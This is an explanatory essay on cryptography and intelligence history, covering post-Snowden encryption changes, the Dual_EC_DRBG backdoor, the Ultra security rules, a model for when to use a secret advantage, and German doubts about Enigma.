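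Encrypting the links did not stop PRISM, because the companies could still read messages on their own servers and be legally ordered to hand them over. Preventing that requires end-to-end encryption, in which only the sender's and recipient's phones hold the keys. WhatsApp finished introducing it for more than a billion users in April 2016. A court can still order WhatsApp to reveal who contacted whom, but the company has no readable copies of the messages to hand over.

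Apple made a similar change to stored data. From September 2014, the iPhone's encryption depended on the owner's passcode, so Apple could not unlock a phone for the police. Google announced the same month that new Android phones would be encrypted by default, though it later relaxed the requirement for slower models.

The companies had a commercial reason to act because foreign customers had learned that American firms might have to give their data to NSA, and European competitors advertised the fact. The companies' engineers could change the protection for hundreds of millions of people, including surveillance targets who had never thought about encryption, although the companies, unlike the German navy in 1942, were not the main targets themselves.

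### Standards bodies withdraw and redesign

The clearest technical loss was a random-number generator called Dual_EC_DRBG. Encryption software needs random numbers to make keys, and anyone who can predict the numbers can work out the keys. The American standards agency, NIST, had approved the generator in 2006 with help from the NSA.

The generator uses two published points, P and Q, on an elliptic curve. Multiplying such a point by a number is easy, but working out the number from the result is practically impossible. At each step the generator holds a secret number s. It publishes most of the digits of sQ's first coordinate as its random output, and uses the first coordinate of sP as its next secret number. Suppose that whoever chose the points knew a number d for which P = dQ. That person could take the output, guess the missing digits to recover sQ, and calculate:

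d(sQ) = s(dQ) = sP

This gives the generator's next secret number, and from it every later output. The usual version of the generator leaves out only 16 bits, so a computer can try all 2¹⁶ = 65,536 possibilities almost at once. Anyone without d would have to do the practically impossible calculation.

Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, two Microsoft researchers, demonstrated this possibility publicly in 2007. They could not show that anyone knew d, and NIST kept the generator in its standard. In September 2013, within days of the Bullrun stories, NIST advised people to stop using it, and the following April NIST removed it from the draft standard. The mathematics had been public for six years, so the new evidence about NSA's intentions must have prompted the change, which makes this the reaction easiest to attribute to Snowden's leak.

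Internet engineers reacted more broadly. In May 2014 the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes technical standards for the internet, published *Pervasive Monitoring Is an Attack*, by Stephen Farrell and Hannes Tschofenig. It said that designers should treat mass surveillance as a technical attack whatever its motive, and make it harder or more expensive where possible. It acknowledged that engineers could not prevent surveillance altogether.

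One result was that the engineers made forward secrecy the normal practice in TLS 1.3, the 2018 version of the main web encryption standard. Under an older way of setting up a secure web connection, an eavesdropper could record encrypted traffic for years and read all of it after obtaining the server's one long-term key. With forward secrecy, the two computers make a temporary key for each connection and then destroy it, so someone who later steals the server's long-term key can't use it to read the recorded traffic. John Walker's expired keys would have been worthless to the KGB under such a system. However, forward secrecy protects only connections made after its adoption. Many sites had also introduced it earlier for their own reasons.

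### Encrypted traffic before and after 2013

Encrypted web traffic grew quickly after the leak. Sandvine, which sells network equipment to internet providers, compared the encrypted share of peak-hour traffic in early 2013 and early 2014. Google counted encrypted email arriving at Gmail from other providers. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, recorded the share of pages users loaded over encrypted connections.

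| Series | Earlier share | Later share |
|---|---|---|
| Sandvine, North America | 2.29% (early 2013) | 3.80% (early 2014) |
| Sandvine, Europe | 1.47% (early 2013) | 6.10% (early 2014) |
| Sandvine, Latin America | 1.80% (early 2013) | 10.37% (early 2014) |
| Google, email arriving at Gmail | 33% (December 2013) | 61% (October 2015) |
| Mozilla, pages loaded | About 40% (December 2015) | 67% (end of 2017) |

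The percentages measure different things. Sandvine counted data, most of which was video, so a large number of encrypted emails would hardly have changed its percentage. Only Sandvine's series begins before June 2013, and two points are too few to show how fast encryption was already growing.

The use of encryption was certainly growing. Gmail had encrypted users' connections by default since 2010, and Twitter since 2012. Facebook began doing so in North America in November 2012 and finished elsewhere in July 2013. Its engineers must have started that work long before Snowden's first documents appeared, but they finished just after. A few companies carry so much of the internet's traffic that one company's decision to encrypt can look like a worldwide reaction to the disclosures.

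Later causes also overlap with the leak. Let's Encrypt, a non-profit service that gives websites free encryption certificates, opened to the public in December 2015 and removed much of the cost and trouble of encrypting a site. Two groups that had been planning such a service separately joined forces in May 2013, a month before the leak. In August 2014 Google began ranking encrypted sites slightly higher in its search results. Snowden may have influenced Google's decision and helped Let's Encrypt find sponsors, but security against criminals was reason enough for both.

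Analysts have no comparison group of countries or companies that the news didn't reach. Any estimate of the leak's effect therefore depends on a forecast of how much traffic would have been encrypted without it.

In April 2016 James Clapper, the US director of national intelligence, said that the leaks had brought forward commercial encryption by seven years. According to Time's *Snowden Leaks Advanced Encryption by 7 Years, U.S. Spy Chief Says*, he was comparing adoption with NSA forecasts from three years before. If encryption in 2016 had reached the level that NSA expected for 2023, the gap was seven years. But this attributes the entire forecasting error to Snowden's leaks. Free certificates and Google's search rankings would also have widened the gap, unless NSA had foreseen them. Outsiders cannot check the figure without the forecasts, but it is believable that the leaks sped up encryption.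 Google's accelerated work on its data-centre links is direct evidence that they sped up at least some of it.

### Did individual targets change their behaviour?

American officials said that terrorists had also reacted. On 12 February 2015 Nicholas Rasmussen, director of the National Counterterrorism Center, told the Senate intelligence committee that some had adopted new encryption, changed email addresses or stopped communicating as before, and that this had reduced collection. The Federation of American Scientists thought some damage plausible but objected that he had not specified which leak led which terrorist to make which change. Rasmussen said that he had given the committee examples in secret, so the public cannot judge how convincing they were.

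Two private companies looked for evidence in open sources in 2014 and reached opposite conclusions. Flashpoint Partners searched more than 2.5 million posts on 38 jihadist forums for words such as "encryption" in English and Arabic. Vice reported that the words became less common after the leaks. Interest rose mainly when somebody released a new program, such as one in February 2013 that encrypted chats on Google and Yahoo. According to The Intercept, Flashpoint also found no clear pattern linking new software releases to the leaks, and judged that the underlying encryption methods had not changed significantly.

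Recorded Future, a company that analyses online data, instead counted new programs and examined how they worked. It found that three organizations released three major new encryption tools within three to five months of the first leaks. GBH (2014) reports that a software specialist took the programs apart for the company. Al-Qaeda had long used a program called Mujahideen Secrets, which had received only minor updates since 2007. The new tools replaced much of its home-made encryption with better open-source code, and some ran on phones.

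| | Flashpoint | Recorded Future |
|---|---|---|
| Main evidence | Words in forum posts, dates of software releases | Dates and code of new programs |
| Finding | No clear effect of the leaks | Faster release of better tools |
| Main weakness | Private behaviour is invisible | Very few events, no comparison group |

The posts Flashpoint studied are a poor measure of what Rasmussen described. A terrorist who has learned about the NSA's methods might change his email address and say nothing about it on a public forum. Fear of surveillance could also reduce the number of posts about encryption. Flashpoint acknowledged that it could not see private messages.

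The three programs Recorded Future cited are too few to establish a trend, and programmers may have begun work on them before June 2013. Bruce Schneier, a security specialist, told GBH that the changes could be ordinary software development. He also expected intelligence agencies to find flaws in the new programs. A new program therefore does not prove that the NSA lost access, especially if few people used it.

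Both findings could be partly right, because organizations can release better software while most of their supporters carry on as before. Neither company measured how many messages NSA could read before and after the leaks, so neither could estimate the harm. The Intercept nevertheless presented Flashpoint's study as a refutation of the officials. It had a stake in the argument, since its founders included the journalists Snowden gave the documents to. Recorded Future had received money from In-Q-Tel, an investment fund that works for the CIA.

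Some targets probably became more careful, since Rasmussen's claim is specific and it would be surprising if nobody had reacted. Public sources do not show a large, general change among jihadists. The companies' decisions probably mattered more, because they also protected targets who did not react.

### The access that survived

The collection that the first PRISM stories exposed has since grown. Clapper's office, ODNI, counts the foreigners and foreign groups that the United States targets under Section 702, through both internet companies and the telecommunications companies that run the cables. Its first report estimated 89,138 targets for 2013. HSToday's *ODNI Releases Annual Transparency Report on Use of National Security Authorities* gives 129,080 for 2017. ODNI's *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026) gives 349,823 for 2025, up from 291,824 the year before and nearly four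 times the 2013 figure.

These are numbers of targets, not of messages that analysts can read. If more people use end-to-end encryption, the government could have more targets and learn less about each. Section 702's purposes also widened in 2025, when the surveillance court approved its use against the international drug trade. But the government would be unlikely to keep adding targets if the collection had become worthless.

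PRISM survived publication because it relied on American companies' legal duty to hand over foreigners' data, not on a hidden flaw. Publication revealed that duty to foreigners but did not remove it. A foreigner could avoid the programme by leaving American services, but would lose touch with everyone who stayed. PRISM differs somewhat from the codebreaking advantage in the U-boat case, because any target who reads a newspaper can know of the danger. It works on people who do not know, do not care or think that nobody is interested in them.

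Two other kinds of access remained after the leak. Companies that cannot read their users' messages may still know who contacted whom and when, which is enough for traffic analysis. Agencies can also break into a phone and read messages after the phone has decrypted them, but this takes more effort per target than tapping a cable, and a software update may end the access.

Access that depends on a law can end when the law expires. Congress has to renew Section 702 periodically, and on 11 June 2026 the House of Representatives failed to pass a short extension. Roll Call's *House vote puts surveillance authority on path to lapse* (2026) reported that a lapse could limit what American agencies collect. CBS News' *A key spy authority, Section 702, is expiring* (2026) described a debate over what expiry would mean in practice. The effect is uncertain partly because the surveillance court approves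 the programme a year at a time, so an existing approval might outlast the statute.

### Why one-sided access is harder to keep

In the Second World War, Britain could exploit a weakness in Enigma without exposing its own messages, because British forces used other machines. Today a general, a terrorist and a bank clerk may all carry the same model of phone. If the NSA finds a flaw in that phone and keeps it secret, it can read a target's messages, but a rival who finds the same flaw can read Americans' messages. Having the flaw repaired would protect the target as well as Americans.

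NSA responded by looking for weaknesses that it believed only the United States could exploit, an approach known inside the agency as "nobody but us". In *Nobody But Us* (2017), the cybersecurity scholar Ben Buchanan argues that this approach once let the United States protect its own communications while reading those of others. He argues that it has become harder to sustain as both sides rely on the same commercial technology and rivals become more capable.

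Dual_EC_DRBG shows how intruders can take over such a weakness. In principle, only someone who knew d could exploit it. Juniper Networks, an American company, used the generator in firewalls that protected the networks of businesses and governments. In 2012, intruders secretly altered Juniper's software and replaced Q with a point of their own. They could then have known the matching d and decrypted private connections through the firewalls without discovering NSA's secret number, if it had one. Juniper did not announce that it had found unauthorized code until December 2015.

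A state with more computing power than its rivals can also, for a time, exploit a weakness that they cannot. *Imperfect Forward Secrecy*, a 2015 paper by David Adrian and colleagues, showed that many servers set up encrypted connections with the same few large prime numbers. An attacker could do one enormous calculation for a prime and then break individual connections with little further computation. The paper estimated that a state could do this for a typical 1,024-bit prime with a machine costing hundreds of millions of dollars. Doing it for the two most common primes would let the state decrypt connections to 18 per cent of the million most popular encrypted websites and 66 per cent of the servers in one common type of private network. Few governments could afford that in 2015, but the cost falls as computers improve, and Americans who use the same primes become exposed to each new state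 that can afford it.

Buchanan's argument applies less well to legal compulsion, because China can find a flaw in an American phone but cannot serve an American court order on Google. This advantage depends on where the companies are and whether they can still read the data they hold, so it shrinks when users move to foreign services or American companies adopt end-to-end encryption. Peter Swire, a law professor, has argued that such secrets also leak sooner than they used to because so many people now have access to them.

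## How acting on decrypted messages exposes the source

A government that keeps its codebreaking secret can still reveal it by acting on the messages it reads. Richard Haver began to doubt the security of the US Navy's communications partly because Soviet ships kept turning up at American exercises. William Weisband feared similar exposure when he asked Moscow to change its ciphers more slowly. But decrypts are useful only if someone acts on them, since reading U-boat orders doesn't help a convoy that still sails into the U-boats.

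A side that can read enemy messages may sometimes do best to stay silent and accept the damage from an attack. The most famous story of this concerns the German air raid on Coventry in November 1940. According to the writer Anthony Cave Brown, the British had warning of the raid but deliberately did not use it, to protect Ultra, their intelligence from broken enemy ciphers. The political scientist Robert Axelrod noted in *The Rational Timing of Surprise* (1979) that the historians Michael Howard and David Kahn disputed this. The Allies usually tried to use Ultra while giving the enemy another explanation for their actions.

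### The rules that protected Ultra

The British security regulations survive in an agreement that the US War Department (1943) approved in June 1943, when the two countries arranged to share intelligence from German, Italian and Japanese military ciphers. The regulations were based on the danger that one captured document or careless attack might make the enemy suspect Ultra, which would then "probably forever be lost to our cause". Because the loss would affect every front, the decision could not be left to a general who would get all of the benefit of a particular attack but bear only a small part of the risk.

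The first protection was to limit who could read Ultra messages. In an army or air force, only the commander, a personal representative and the senior intelligence and operations officers could see them, and they had to burn each message after acting on it. Lower headquarters received ordinary orders, which could never include the precise time, date or place of an enemy operation that Ultra had revealed. Pilots were told only what they might have found out in some other way, such as from air reconnaissance, so a captured pilot could not reveal the secret.

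The regulations also barred commanders from attacking a particular ship or land target unless aircraft or ground troops had reconnoitred it as well. Commanders had to make sure that the enemy could not trace any action to Ultra alone, and a "momentary tactical advantage" did not justify risking exposure of the source.

A reconnaissance flight confirmed the location of a target found through decrypted messages and gave the Germans another explanation for the attack that followed. An officer whose trucks were attacked an hour after an aircraft passed overhead could blame the aircraft rather than suspect the ciphers. This worked well for a single attack, but if Allied aircraft flew straight to the right wood or stretch of sea week after week, the pattern would itself be evidence that the Allies were reading German messages.

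After the war, USCIB, the board that had investigated the American losses of 1948, reviewed these methods in *US and UK Policies and Practices in the Dissemination of COMINT* (communications intelligence), which lists several other disguises. Staff could attribute information from a decrypt to prisoners, deserters, sighting reports or secret agents, some of whom they invented. They could also attribute it to a weaker cipher, whose loss would harm the Allies less. In the Atlantic, the US Navy gave its ships the positions of U-boats as if direction-finding stations had located them. In the Pacific, American submarine commanders received information in messages full of slang, which disguised its origin.

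Smith inferred that the Soviet Union probably took similar care with what it learned from John Walker's keys. If so, that care did not stop Haver from noticing the ships.

### What secrecy cost the Allies

Early in the war, the British disguised all their high-grade decrypts as reports from secret agents. Brigadier John Tiltman, a senior British codebreaker, later described three kinds of reader. Some knew the truth and used the reports properly. Others guessed it, and sometimes used the reports carelessly because nobody had given them the rules. The rest believed the cover story and threw the reports away as the work of "untrustworthy scoundrels". The British had dropped the disguise by the end of 1943, apparently for political reasons.

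The French First Army had a similar problem in the last year of the war. It served under an American army group that received Ultra, but the French were not allowed to know Ultra existed. The Americans kept telling them that the German forces opposite were about a quarter the size of the French army, while the French believed those forces were four times its size. According to the American officer who handled Ultra there, the French protested for about six months before they began to trust the estimates.

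Showing decrypted messages to too few people can also defeat the purpose of codebreaking. American codebreakers were reading Japan's main diplomatic cipher in 1941, and a congressional inquiry into the attack on Pearl Harbor criticized how few officials had seen the results. It concluded that officials in Washington had considered the fact that the ciphers were broken more important than the information in the messages. In its view, careful paraphrasing could have protected the source while letting more people use the information.

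### Marburg and the ammunition factories

From 1944 the US Army attached specially trained officers to the headquarters that received Ultra, to brief commanders and advise them on using the information safely. A study in NSA's records, based on these officers' reports, describes preventing direct use of Ultra without cover as their most difficult job. Commanders, who were responsible for winning battles, at times found the temptation almost irresistible. One officer put up a poster that reduced the regulations to five simple rules.

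An attack near Marburg, in Germany, followed the rules closely. Early one morning a decrypt revealed a large number of German vehicles in some woods. The American air staff ordered a reconnaissance flight over an area that included the woods, and the pilot reported the vehicles. Fighter-bombers already flying nearby then attacked, and by evening their pilots claimed to have destroyed more than 400 vehicles. The Germans could have attributed the attack to the reconnaissance flight, and the attacking pilots needed to be told only what the reconnaissance pilot had seen.

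Officers could also use Ultra to check other sources, which left even less for the enemy to notice. During the Normandy campaign, a captured German pilot said he was based near Essay. An American intelligence officer without access to Ultra had never heard of an airfield there and recommended bombing Lessay instead. The Ultra officer at a higher headquarters knew from decrypts that German fighters were using Essay and that the Germans had ploughed up the airfield at Lessay. Reconnaissance photographs of the area the prisoner had described showed three airfields, and the Americans attacked all of them the next day. The prisoner's statement and the photographs were enough to explain the raid without Ultra.

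An attack in March 1945 had much weaker cover. The German commander in the west refused to give one army group all the ammunition from two factories, because they supplied all the medium field howitzers on the western front. The Allied air forces knew of the factories but had never attacked them. When the US Ninth Air Force received the decrypt, its director of operations immediately decided to destroy them. Aircraft destroyed both within hours and bombed at least two similar targets nearby as cover.

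The Army study lists this as a typical example of how commanders used Ultra, but the operation strained the regulations. The study mentions no reconnaissance flight. The extra targets could explain why the Allies were bombing that kind of factory, but not why they had hit these two so soon after a signal named them as the only source of supply. A German officer who compared the times of the signal and the bombing might have suspected that the Allies were reading the cipher.

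### The British disclosure of 1927

British ministers had taken far less care with Soviet diplomatic telegrams in 1927. On 12 May police raided the London offices of Arcos, a Soviet trading company, to look for a missing military document. They did not find it, and Stanley Baldwin's government wanted other evidence to justify breaking off relations with the Soviet Union. On 24 May Baldwin quoted decrypted Soviet telegrams in the House of Commons. Other ministers quoted them in the debate, and the government published several in an official paper.

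Moscow moved its diplomatic messages to one-time pads, and British codebreakers could read almost none of them for the rest of the interwar period. The pads remained secure until a wartime printing mistake made Venona possible.

The British government could have broken off relations with Moscow without quoting a single telegram. Quoting them gained only public support for the decision, and no cover story can explain why a prime minister has the exact words of a secret message. Ministers may have expected a smaller loss. In 1923 Lord Curzon, then foreign secretary, quoted intercepted Soviet messages in a protest to Moscow. The Soviet government changed its ciphers, but British codebreakers later broke the new ones.

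### A rule for when to act

Axelrod treated cracked codes, double agents and new weapons as versions of one problem. Each can surprise an opponent, but using it may reveal it, so its owner has to decide whether the occasion is important enough to risk exposing it.

He illustrated the value of patience with a dice game. His figures fit a game in which each roll costs $3.50 and the player can stop after any roll to collect $3 for every point on the die. A player who accepts any roll makes $7 on average. Waiting for a three or higher raises this to $8.25, but a player who insists on a six pays for so many rolls that he loses $3 on average.

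Axelrod and Iliev (2014), in *Timing of cyber conflict*, developed the idea for states that know of a secret weakness in another side's computers. In their model waiting costs nothing directly, but the target may fix the weakness before anyone has used it. The model applies equally well to a broken cipher. It needs five quantities:

- s, the stakes, meaning what the holder would gain by acting now;
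- P, persistence, the chance that the advantage survives the next period if the holder does not use it;
- S, stealth, the chance that it survives if the holder does;
- w, the discount factor, which is 0.9 if a gain next year is worth 90 per cent of the same gain today;
- V, the value of having the advantage at the start of a period, before the holder knows the stakes.

A holder who acts gains s now and keeps the advantage with probability S, which is worth s + wSV in all. A holder who waits gains nothing now but keeps the advantage with the higher probability P, which is worth wPV. Acting is therefore at least as good as waiting if

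s + wSV ≥ wPV

Moving wSV to the other side gives the threshold T, the lowest stakes at which the holder should act:

T = wV(P − S)

P − S is the extra risk from using the advantage, and wV is what the holder stands to lose next period. The threshold is high when the advantage is valuable and would probably survive if left unused, but probably not if used.

V depends in turn on how the holder behaves. Let q be the chance that the stakes reach the threshold in a given period, and G the average gain when they do. Then

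V = q(G + wSV) + (1 − q)wPV

and solving for V gives

V = qG / [1 − wP + qw(P − S)]

The holder can calculate V for each possible threshold and choose the one that gives the highest value.

### A worked example

Suppose the stakes each year are equally likely to be 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 or 6, with w = 0.9 and S = 0.3. The table compares an advantage that would very probably last another year if unused (P = 0.9) with one that has an even chance of lasting (P = 0.5).

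| Act when stakes reach | Chance of acting, q | Average gain, G | V if P = 0.9 | V if P = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3.5 | 4.79 | 4.79 |
| 2 | 5/6 | 4 | 5.21 | 4.76 |
| 3 | 2/3 | 4.5 | 5.45 | 4.48 |
| 4 | 1/2 | 5 | 5.43 | 3.91 |
| 5 | 1/3 | 5.5 | 4.95 | 3.01 |
| 6 | 1/6 | 6 | 3.57 | 1.72 |

With P = 0.9, the best policy is to act when the stakes are 3 or more. This matches the formula, which gives T = 0.9 × 5.45 × (0.9 − 0.3), or about 2.9. With P = 0.5, the highest value of V is 4.79, so T = 0.9 × 4.79 × (0.5 − 0.3), or about 0.9. The stakes are never lower than 1, so in this case the holder should always act.

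Anyone who expects to lose a secret source soon should therefore use it earlier, even for a modest gain. This makes the attack on the ammunition factories easier to defend, because by March 1945 the war against Germany was nearly over and there was little future intelligence left to protect.

The best policy gives up some chance of keeping the advantage in order to use it. In the example with P = 0.9, a holder who acts at 3 or more has a 50 per cent chance of still having the advantage a year later. Never acting would raise that chance to 90 per cent, but the holder would gain nothing from the advantage.

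Cover, such as reconnaissance flights and careful orders, raises S. If it raised S from 0.3 to 0.8 in the same example, V would rise from 5.45 to 12.58 and T would fall to about 1.1. The holder could then act whenever the stakes were 2 or more. The Ultra regulations restricted each commander but let the Allies use decrypts more often over the whole war. Quoting a telegram in Parliament reduces S almost to zero, so it makes sense only if the immediate gain exceeds wPV, the discounted value of what the holder could expect to learn by staying silent.

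The holder has more reason to wait when the stakes are occasionally very high. If the six equally likely stakes were 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, with P = 0.9 and S = 0.3, the threshold would be about 11.7. The holder would then act only at 16 or 32, in one year out of three instead of two out of three. Axelrod and Iliev conclude that a target should not judge its safety by what happens in quiet times, because an attacker may be saving its best methods for a crisis.

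Axelrod and Iliev test the model on several cases. Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear plant, relied on four zero-days, which are software flaws unknown to those who could fix them. The software's makers might have fixed any of these flaws at any time, so the flaws had low persistence, and the attackers apparently used the worm as soon as they could. China's halt in rare earth exports to Japan in 2010 was a poor use of a different kind of secret strength. Japan released a detained Chinese trawler captain within three days, but importing countries then invested in other supplies. Axelrod and Iliev argue that China should have waited for a more important dispute, because its control of the market would probably have lasted for years. The 1927 disclosure looks like the same mistake.

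### Where the assumptions fail

The model assumes that the holder knows P, S and the likelihood of each level of stakes. Axelrod and Iliev suggest estimating stealth from past attacks, and note that attacks using zero-days have lasted 312 days on average. Such an average is a poor guide to how a particular government will react. For example, someone who judged the danger of quoting Soviet telegrams by what happened after 1923 would have expected Moscow to switch to new ciphers that Britain could break.

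Moderate mistakes may not matter much, however. In the worked example, a holder who believes P is 0.5 when it is 0.9 will always act and so get 4.79 instead of 5.45, about 12 per cent less. With the stakes that run from 1 to 32, the same mistake reduces the result by about 16 per cent. Thresholds of 3 and 4 give almost the same result in the first case.

A more serious problem is that the model gives every use the same stealth (S). The Germans could have put one well-timed attack down to luck and a second to good reconnaissance, but a tenth would have been harder to explain. If evidence builds up, S falls with each use, and the holder should generally become more selective unless the advantage is about to end anyway.

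The model also treats each year's stakes as a new roll of the die, independent of earlier stakes and of anything the holder does. Paulson and Griffin, in *Better Timing of Cyber Conflict*, object that tomorrow's stakes depend on today's. They also find the stakes too vaguely defined, since politicians may call every situation important. Their first objection is strong in a war, where high stakes in the first week of a campaign usually mean high stakes in the second. A holder who loses the source at the start will then be without it when it is most valuable. A successful attack can also shorten the campaign and reduce the value of later decrypts.

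In Paulson and Griffin's alternative model, a state chooses when to start using a cyber weapon and then keeps using it. The state gains until the target discovers the weapon and loses afterwards. If the gains and losses are constant or change at a steady rate, the state should start at once or not at all. Paulson and Griffin also simulated gains that rose and fell at random over ten periods. It was usually best to wait until the end when the changes were small and to start early when they were large. But they picked the best date in each simulation after seeing the gains, which a real decision-maker could not do. Their model suits a bugged telephone better than Ultra, because a codebreaker can act on one message and ignore the next.

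Axelrod pointed out that if the risk of losing a secret is the same every year, the secret is more likely to be lost between important events in peacetime, because those events are further apart. A holder who expects a long peace therefore has less reason to save the advantage for a war, and more reason to use it to influence the other side's military spending and deployments.

Finally, the model assumes that an advantage either survives completely or disappears. Hut 8 lost the U-boats' cipher in March 1943 and recovered it within nine days, and American analysts could still read unenciphered Soviet telegrams after 1948. Suppose that a holder keeps a fraction r of the advantage's value after the target reacts. The same comparison as before then gives

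T = wV(P − S)(1 − r)

For a source of a given value V, a holder who expects to keep half of that value after acting should act at half the stakes required of one who expects to lose it all. The estimate of r, the share kept, is as uncertain as the others, and Britain would probably have set it too high in 1927.

Discovery can also harm a holder beyond the loss of intelligence. Paulson and Griffin cite the alleged American spying on German chancellor Angela Merkel's phone, the discovery of which damaged relations between the two countries. A holder who expects such harm should set a higher threshold for acting on the intelligence, especially if the target is an ally.

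## Why targets go on using broken ciphers

Cover stories and reconnaissance flights only partly explain why Ultra survived. The German navy noticed Allied ships and aircraft arriving where they had no obvious reason to be. It asked several times whether its cipher was to blame, and kept Enigma each time. The US Navy also kept its ciphers through years of similar doubts, while John Walker was selling the keys. Before a target gives up a cipher, it has to reject the other explanations for what it sees and have something better to use.

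### The German inquiries, 1939 to 1944

The German army got its first warning that Enigma had been broken in late 1939, before the U-boat war had properly begun. Its codebreakers captured a group of Polish cryptanalysts and found decrypts of German messages among their papers. Meyer's *Der Fall WICHER*, an NSA history named after the Polish project, recounts that the prisoners admitted breaking Enigma but gave no details of the method. The young mathematicians who could have explained it had escaped.

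German experts then looked for a flaw themselves and found that operators were enciphering each message's starting position twice, which in some cases could reveal the key. Exploiting this would have taken a special machine or a long job on punched-card equipment. The Poles had built such a machine, but the experts doubted that they had attempted anything so large. In 1940 the Germans changed the procedure and raised the number of plugboard cables from six pairs to ten, and their concern subsided. Wilhelm Fenner, a senior codebreaker at the armed forces high command, never saw the captured decrypts, because an army officer on bad terms with him kept them.

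The German navy began to have doubts in 1941. Its codebreaking service, B-Dienst, was locating British convoys accurately, but U-boats sent to meet them often found no ships. Dönitz thought it unlikely that so many convoys had changed course at the right moment by chance. In September a British submarine was waiting when three U-boats met in a remote bay in the Cape Verde Islands.

The naval communications service, which was responsible for the navy's ciphers, investigated their security and reassured Dönitz. Mulligan (1985), in *The German Navy Evaluates Its Cryptographic Security, October 1941*, examines one such assessment, which found no problem. The navy suspected spies in occupied France, who could watch U-boats leave port. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, Dönitz tightened security at the bases, told fewer people about U-boat operations and began disguising the positions given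 in messages. The disguised positions sometimes delayed the British.

Early in 1943 Allied forces attacked tanker U-boats at the places where they were due to refuel others, and Dönitz asked again whether his ciphers had been broken. This time the Germans had unusually good evidence, because B-Dienst was reading the Admiralty's daily estimate of U-boat positions. Dönitz wrote in his memoirs that his staff compared these estimates with what the British could have learned in other ways. They decided that radar and direction finding explained nearly all of them. The German navy also searched its ranks for spies.

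In August 1943, Germany received two pieces of evidence suggesting that the Allies were reading its U-boat messages. The German navy reviewed its recent U-boat rendezvous and found that Allied forces had visited every one between 3 and 11 August. On 10 August, German military intelligence received a message through Switzerland from a Swiss-American secretary in the US Navy Department, who reported that the Allies had been deciphering orders to U-boats for several months and were reading all of them.

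The navy's security staff replied that the enemy could not be reading naval messages continuously. They accepted that the enemy might have taken keys from a sinking U-boat, so they ordered an emergency change, using the procedure that left Hut 8 only eight rotor orders to test. Times Higher Education's *Misplaced trust in signal security* (2007), a review of a book by the historian Rebecca Ratcliff, says that the navy took little action on the secretary's warning. The emergency change would have been a reasonable response to a stolen key list.

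The next crisis followed the loss of the submarine UIT-22 and the tanker Brake at an Indian Ocean rendezvous in March 1944. The navy responded by giving U-boats individual keys, which came into use late that year. A key stolen from one boat would not open another's messages, but the change also made codebreaking much harder because each key protected only a small amount of traffic.

In 1944 the navy also told a young lieutenant, Hans-Joachim Frowein, to study Enigma's security. Within a few months he showed that an enemy could recover the key from a crib of 25 letters, or 50 in Meyer's account. Frowein received a decoration, but the navy ordered new rotors too late to matter.

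Meyer argues that from 1943 the Germans behaved as if they knew about a large, mechanized attack on Enigma. That year the air force told its signals intelligence staff in northern Italy to send secret information by enciphered teleprinter and to use Enigma only in exceptional cases. The Germans also spread their traffic over many more keys. But most of these measures would also make sense if the Germans blamed captured keys and traitors. Meyer notes that they never made the simple changes that would have stopped the codebreakers, and concludes that they apparently never learned of the attack. They also continued to trust their enciphered teleprinters completely, though the Allies were reading that traffic too.

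### What the number of settings hid

Much of the navy's confidence came from the number of ways to set an Enigma, and most of that number came from the plugboard. With ten cables, an operator can connect the 26 letters of the alphabet in

26! / (6! × 10! × 2¹⁰) = 150,738,274,937,250

different ways. The divisors allow for the six letters left unconnected, the order of the ten cables and the two ends of each cable, none of which makes a difference. Multiplying by the 5,905,536 rotor orders and positions of the three-rotor naval machine gives about 8.9 × 10²⁰ settings. A device that tested a billion of them every second would need about 28,000 years to try them all.

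Miller (2019), in *The Cryptographic Mathematics of Enigma*, attributes German confidence partly to the huge number of possible Enigma settings. The calculation is correct, but it measures the work of an enemy who knows nothing about the message and tries every setting. Turing's bombe did not have to try every plugboard setting, only the rotor settings, which took one machine about a week. Ratcliff (2003), in *How Statistics Led the Germans to Believe Enigma Secure*, argues that the Germans relied on the statistics and neglected the practical mathematics of cipher machines.

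German experts considered attacks cleverer than trying every setting. Before the war they calculated that an enemy would need about 30 messages enciphered from the same starting position, and they knew of no attack that could overcome an unknown plugboard. In March 1944 the army's cryptographers estimated that four messages might be enough for an enemy with elaborate machinery. They also judged the navy's Enigma procedures "totally inadequate". Enigma's basic design had hardly changed between the two estimates, but the army had begun to assume a better-equipped enemy.

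Germany had people who could have made that assumption earlier. Erich Hüttenhain, an astronomer by training, joined the armed forces' cipher department in 1937. Two years later he examined a new Siemens teleprinter cipher that the army thought secure and found he could break it with a hundred letters and no crib. Some of Germany's best mathematicians were working on ciphers, so Weierud and Zabell (2019), in *German Mathematicians and Cryptology in WWII*, blame the faulty assessments of Enigma on how Germany used them. Germany had six major codebreaking organizations, most of which cooperated little, and the navy's had relatively few mathematicians.

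### Naval Cypher No. 3

While the German navy was concluding that Enigma was secure, its codebreaking service, B-Dienst, was reading the cipher that British, Canadian and American ships used for Atlantic convoys. Naval Cypher No. 3 worked like Japan's JN-25, with a codebook and a separate table of figures to disguise the code groups. Each table had 15,000 groups of figures, and hundreds of ships and shore stations used the same one. As traffic grew, more messages used the same stretch of the table. B-Dienst could compare these overlapping messages, as Venona's codebreakers did with messages from duplicated pads, but it had far more of them.

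The joint cipher came into force in June 1941 and carried little traffic until the United States entered the war in December. The Admiralty's *Review of the Security of Naval Codes and Cyphers* (1945), based on captured documents and interrogations, records that B-Dienst had made very substantial progress by the middle of February 1942. At times that year it was reading as much as 80 per cent of the messages it intercepted. The cipher had its own call signs, so German analysts could easily pick out its messages, and they could often guess the addresses.

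The British tried to strengthen the system without replacing the codebook.

| Date | Change | Effect on B-Dienst |
|---|---|---|
| 1 April 1942 | A second table for the Atlantic and a new way of indicating where in the table a message started | Little or no difficulty |
| 1 August 1942 | Addresses and text enciphered from separate pages | No appreciable setback |
| 15 December 1942 | Starting points disguised | A setback, largely overcome by February 1943 |
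| 10 June 1943 | Naval Cypher No. 5 replaces No. 3 | No further success with Naval Cypher |

The August change made matters worse in one respect by causing more messages to overlap. Clerks now had only half the pages for the main text of their messages, and traffic reached a new peak that month.

British cryptographers worried about the cipher long before they had proof that it was broken. In 1941 the Admiralty told the fleet that it could no longer treat its best codes as unbreakable, even if everyone followed the rules. Its experts tracked how much traffic each table carried. By April 1943 they took it as certain that the Germans had worked out many groups in the codebook, because ships had used the tables so heavily.

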